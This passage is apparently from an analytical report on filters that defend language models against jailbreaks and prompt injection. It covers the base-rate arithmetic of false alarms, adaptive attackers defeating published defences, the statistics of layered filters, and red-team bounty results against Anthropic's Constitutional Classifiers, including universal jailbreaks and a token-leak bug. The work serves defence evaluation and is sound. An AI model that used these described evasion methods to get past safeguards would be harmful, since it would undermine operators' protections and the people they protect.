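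The gate takes the highest of three scores, which should make false alarms more common. If each score were wrongly high for 2% of harmless messages, and the errors were independent, the gate would suppress about 6% of harmless messages (1 − 0.98³). Goertzel and Yibelo nevertheless expect few false alarms on innocent messages that mention a policy or configuration, because the gate combines several signals. Averaging the scores, or requiring two to agree, would cause fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

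There is no data to settle the matter. The paper discusses Policy Puppetry only as a hypothetical case and leaves testing to future work.

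## False alarms, adaptive attackers and layered filters

A filter can do well on a benchmark and still give mostly false alarms in deployment, because real traffic contains a much smaller share of attacks than the benchmark does. Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts and 100 of them are attacks. A filter with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate flags 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts. The table compares this result with a test set in which half the prompts are attacks, and with a stricter filter.

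| Setting | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 1% false-positive rate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 10 | 99% |
| Service, 1% false-positive rate | 100 | 999,900 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Service, 0.05% false-positive rate | 100 | 999,900 | 95 | 500 | 16% |

The last column follows from Bayes' theorem:

share of alarms that are correct = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

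Here r is the recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the share of prompts that are attacks. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false unless f is smaller than about r × b. In this example the threshold is 0.0095%, or about one in 10,500 harmless prompts.

Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, F1 depends on how common attacks are, because it includes precision, the share in the table's last column. The filter with a 1% false-positive rate has an F1 of 97% on the test set and 2% in service. A published F1 is therefore of little use to an operator unless the test had a realistic share of attacks.

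The 100 attacks are a hypothetical number, and a service that attracts attackers may receive many more. With 10,000 attacks in a million prompts, nearly half of the alarms would be correct. But the false-positive rate can also be higher than 1%, especially for technical text or for long prompts that the filter scores in pieces.

### What happens after a flag

The simplest response to a flagged prompt is to block it. This stops the attack, but every false alarm becomes a wrongful refusal. If errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a month has about a 40% chance of at least one wrongful refusal at a 1% false-positive rate, and about a 2.5% chance at a 0.05% rate.

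The operator can instead have people review the flags. At two minutes each, reviewing the 10,094 flags in the example would take about 336 hours a month, compared with 20 hours for the stricter filter's flags. The attacker will already have the answer unless the system holds the reply until the review is over. Review still helps the operator close accounts and find new attacks, which methods such as Rapid Response need as examples.

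Another option is to send flagged prompts to a slower, more accurate check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of such a system on its own traffic. A lightweight detector sent about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. In a million prompts, that is about 55,000 extra checks but only 500 refusals. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the first detector because they only add computing time. The first detector needs high recall, however, because attacks it misses never reach the larger classifier.

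Test results can depend heavily on how the tester counts prompts sent for review. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested filters that check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database. One filter, a language model acting as judge, referred 47 of 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. The higher figure applies to an operator with no reviewers.

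### Why fixed tests overstate protection

People write the attacks in a fixed test set without seeing the filter's decisions, but someone attacking a live service can see which attempts fail and change them. If a filter misses 5% of the test attacks, an adaptive attacker looks for a prompt like the ones it misses and reuses it. Recall depends on the set of attacks as well as the filter, so if a thousand people copy that prompt, recall on their attacks will be close to zero even though the filter hasn't changed.

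*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that adaptive attackers defeated 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that adaptive attacks still succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had done best on fixed tests.

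*PromptArmor* (2025) reports low error rates for its defence against an automated tool that revised its attacks using feedback. In *PIArena*, however, 92% of the rewritten instructions succeeded against the same defence. The two tests used different tasks and attackers, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that success in one test is weak evidence that a defence will work in others.

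*RAISED* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. Its adaptive test failed because the attacking tool received no feedback it could use to improve, so the paper does not count the failure as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. To judge a claim of robustness, a reader needs to know how hard the attackers tried and what they could learn from each attempt.

How well a defence compares with others can also depend on the attacker. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, a small open model. A guard model was by far the strongest, letting only 3% of attacks succeed, but a different type of attack succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. Another safeguard, a probe on the model's activations, separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93,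 but it blocked only 30 of 800 prompts from attackers who had adapted to one of the safeguards or to the undefended model.

### What an output filter adds

An output filter can check whether the answer is harmful without analyzing the invented dialogue in a many-shot prompt or the configuration format of Policy Puppetry. Dilution is also a smaller problem, because answers are usually much shorter than prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and replies 600 in a sample of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges.

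*PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?* (Zhang, Zhang and Foerster, 2024) describes a simple output filter that asks the model to repeat its own answer, on the theory that a safety-trained model will repeat harmless text but refuse to repeat harmful text. The filter then compares the two texts using BLEU, a score from translation research that measures how closely sequences of words match. If the score is below a threshold, the filter withholds the original answer.

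The usual alternative was to ask the model whether its answer was harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that this works less well than their method because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, not to classify text. On Llama 2 7B, their method reduced the false-positive rate from 24.8% to 2.0% at 90% recall. However, the attacks came from a fixed collection. A 2.0% rate would also produce about 20,000 false alarms in a million harmless prompts.

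Chatbots usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so an output filter may have to decide before the answer is complete. Sharma and colleagues' classifier predicts after every token whether the full answer will be harmful, and stops the model if the score is too high. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the complete system stopped about 95.5% before any harmful information appeared and another 1.17% after some had, for a total of 96.7%.

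Some answers are hard to judge without the question. "Mix equal parts and leave overnight" could come from a bread recipe or from something dangerous. An output filter for harmful content also has little to detect after a direct prompt injection like the one against HiddenLayer's healthcare chatbot. If the model can also take actions, the operator needs a check before each one, because checking the final reply can't undo an e-mail the model has already sent.

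### The arithmetic of two filters

Suppose an operator uses an input filter and an output filter, and blocks an exchange if either flags it. Each filter misses 10% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges. If their errors are independent, an attack gets past both 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Either filter can cause a false alarm, so their false-positive rates roughly add, giving a combined rate of 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

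If the filters tend to miss the same attacks, the combined miss rate is higher:

combined miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the misses. The table uses this formula for the two filters, on the assumption that their false alarms have the same correlation as their misses.

| Correlation | Attacks missed by both | Harmless exchanges flagged by either |
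|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.99% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 1.69% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 1.40% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

If two filters are perfectly correlated, the second flags nothing new and only adds computing costs. Correlated false alarms overlap, so the combined false alarm rate rises less than it would with independent filters, but this doesn't help catch more attacks.

Yang measured how much misses overlap. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% would have been missed by both, but the measured overlap was 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of 174 pattern rules missed 13.4% on its own, but the rules and one of the judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.

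This is a good argument for combining different kinds of filter, but the rules also have to cover the right subject. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions on cloud and infrastructure tasks, which they did not target. When Yang added rules for such tasks, the rule set's miss rate fell, but the added rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges would have missed. Nobody adapted the actions to the filters in these tests, and Yang cautions that the results do not establish independence.

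Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their safeguards against adaptive attackers. They attacked each safeguard separately and counted the harmful requests that succeeded against all of them, then attacked the whole stack. Without the guard model, the separate tests predicted a 47% success rate against the other six safeguards combined. The actual rate was 57%, compared with 65% for the strongest of the six alone. Combining the six therefore lowered the success rate by 8 percentage points rather than the predicted 18.

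The separate tests also underestimated false alarms. They predicted that a stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Many of these prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

Filters may miss the same attacks because they are similar, or because some harmful requests are easier to get answered whatever the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that accounting for these differences between requests removed 71% of the correlation among the safeguards other than the guard model. An operator who replaces one filter with a very different one may therefore gain less than the difference in design suggests.

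A system can also combine the scores of two filters instead of letting each one block on its own. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores of an activation probe and a separate classifier, and set a single threshold to keep refusals at 0.1% on a collection of ordinary conversations. This avoids adding the two false-positive rates. The probe and the classifier gave matching results less often than two separate classifiers did, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers.

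### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the most extensively tested filters of this kind with published results. They target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they probably would not stop a many-shot attack that asks for help with fraud.

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions and answers about both kinds of subject. The researchers added translations, paraphrases, known types of jailbreak and new attacks written by another model. They also included a large collection of harmless text to limit false alarms. They used this data to train two classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the answer.

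Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and estimate that 183 took an active part. The participants received ten forbidden questions and a description of the system, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that worked across the questions. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. Participants could see which of their answers had passed and try once more. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

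None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report contained answers to more than five. One apparent success came from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Testing the classifiers alone would not have revealed that error.

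Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts with different defences in place:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | 16% |
| Model with safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier made the largest difference, and the output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the remaining successes. The first model's low rate shows that most of the prompts would not have produced a detailed harmful answer even without safeguards.

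The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use, since it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, covering only chemical weapons, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. It reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%. But the participants spent their thousands of hours testing the prototype and never attacked this version with the low refusal rate.

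Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful attacks on the prototype. Sharma and colleagues regard the output classifier as a defence against it, because the final answer still has to contain the harmful information. The result is encouraging, but they don't report the number of many-shot attempts or a separate success rate. Participants tried role play and prompt injection, but the study has no result for configuration-style prompts such as Policy Puppetry, which HiddenLayer published later.

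### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues later built a version of the original design with separate input and output classifiers and a much lower refusal rate. Participants who tested it found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of these let attackers get answers to every test question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. So the earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak did not mean that the design could not be beaten.

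To fix this, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It can detect harm that isn't apparent from either text alone, but it used 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, an activation probe does this screening. It needs almost no extra compute because it uses activations the protected model has already computed. For suspicious exchanges, the system bases its final decision on a weighted average of the probe's score and a larger classifier's score.

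| System | Attack attempts | Serious weaknesses | Refusals of real traffic | Cost relative to the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Participants spent about 1,736 hours testing the final system and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find and did not work on all eight test questions. A weakness counted as serious if the attack got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

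The final system's clearest improvement is that it uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, which should make it practical to check every exchange. The evidence that it is also the hardest to attack is weaker, because the counts are so small. Testers found one weakness in 198,000 attempts, and we would expect between one and two at the rate for the two classifiers in sequence. Even at the older design's rate, we would expect only between three and four, with roughly a 12% chance of finding at most one if discoveries were independent. The questions and rewards also differed between tests.

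Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The new design alone therefore cannot explain most of the drop. Because the 0.05% also includes correct refusals, it is an upper limit on the share of all traffic wrongly refused.

The researchers also reported no separate result for the final system against many-shot or configuration-style attacks. When they compared probes with classifiers, they limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens, less than a third of the length of Anthropic's longest many-shot prompts. Expert attackers outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for the previous version, which ran the two classifiers in sequence, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic employees carried out the study, so an independent test of the final system at full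 prompt length would be valuable.

### Useful layer or false confidence

Supporters of filters argue that filters can reduce harm without stopping every attack. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a dangerous project that requires many correct answers in a row. They assume a 95% chance of completing each step with an unprotected model, and their figures for the best attacker imply a 77% chance with the classifiers in place. The chance of completing ten steps in a row then falls from 60% to 7%. A filter that takes days to defeat may also discourage people who would otherwise copy a prompt from a website.

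However, an attacker can ask again after a bad answer, and the steps are not really independent, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. The time needed to defeat a filter may also delay only the first person who succeeds, since that person can publish the prompt. The calculation is not reassuring where one success is enough to cause harm, as when an e-mail assistant leaks a password.

Critics argue that filters can make a system less safe by giving operators false confidence. A company that reads "99% of attacks detected" may give an agent access to private data it would otherwise have withheld. Adding another filter may not help much. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several safeguards combined, and conclude that more detectors do not solve the underlying problem.

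But Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues further that layers which detect different signals force an attacker to evade all of them at once. Yang's results with rules and judges give this some support, though only for attacks that had not been adapted to evade the defences.

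The objection that filters create false confidence is strongest when an operator uses a filter to justify giving a model more access. The operator can avoid this by deciding what the model may read and do as if there were no filter, then adding one to reduce the number of attacks that reach the model. A chatbot that can only write text has less access to restrict, so its safety depends more on the filters. That makes it especially important to have skilled attackers test the whole system, including the software that acts on each flag.
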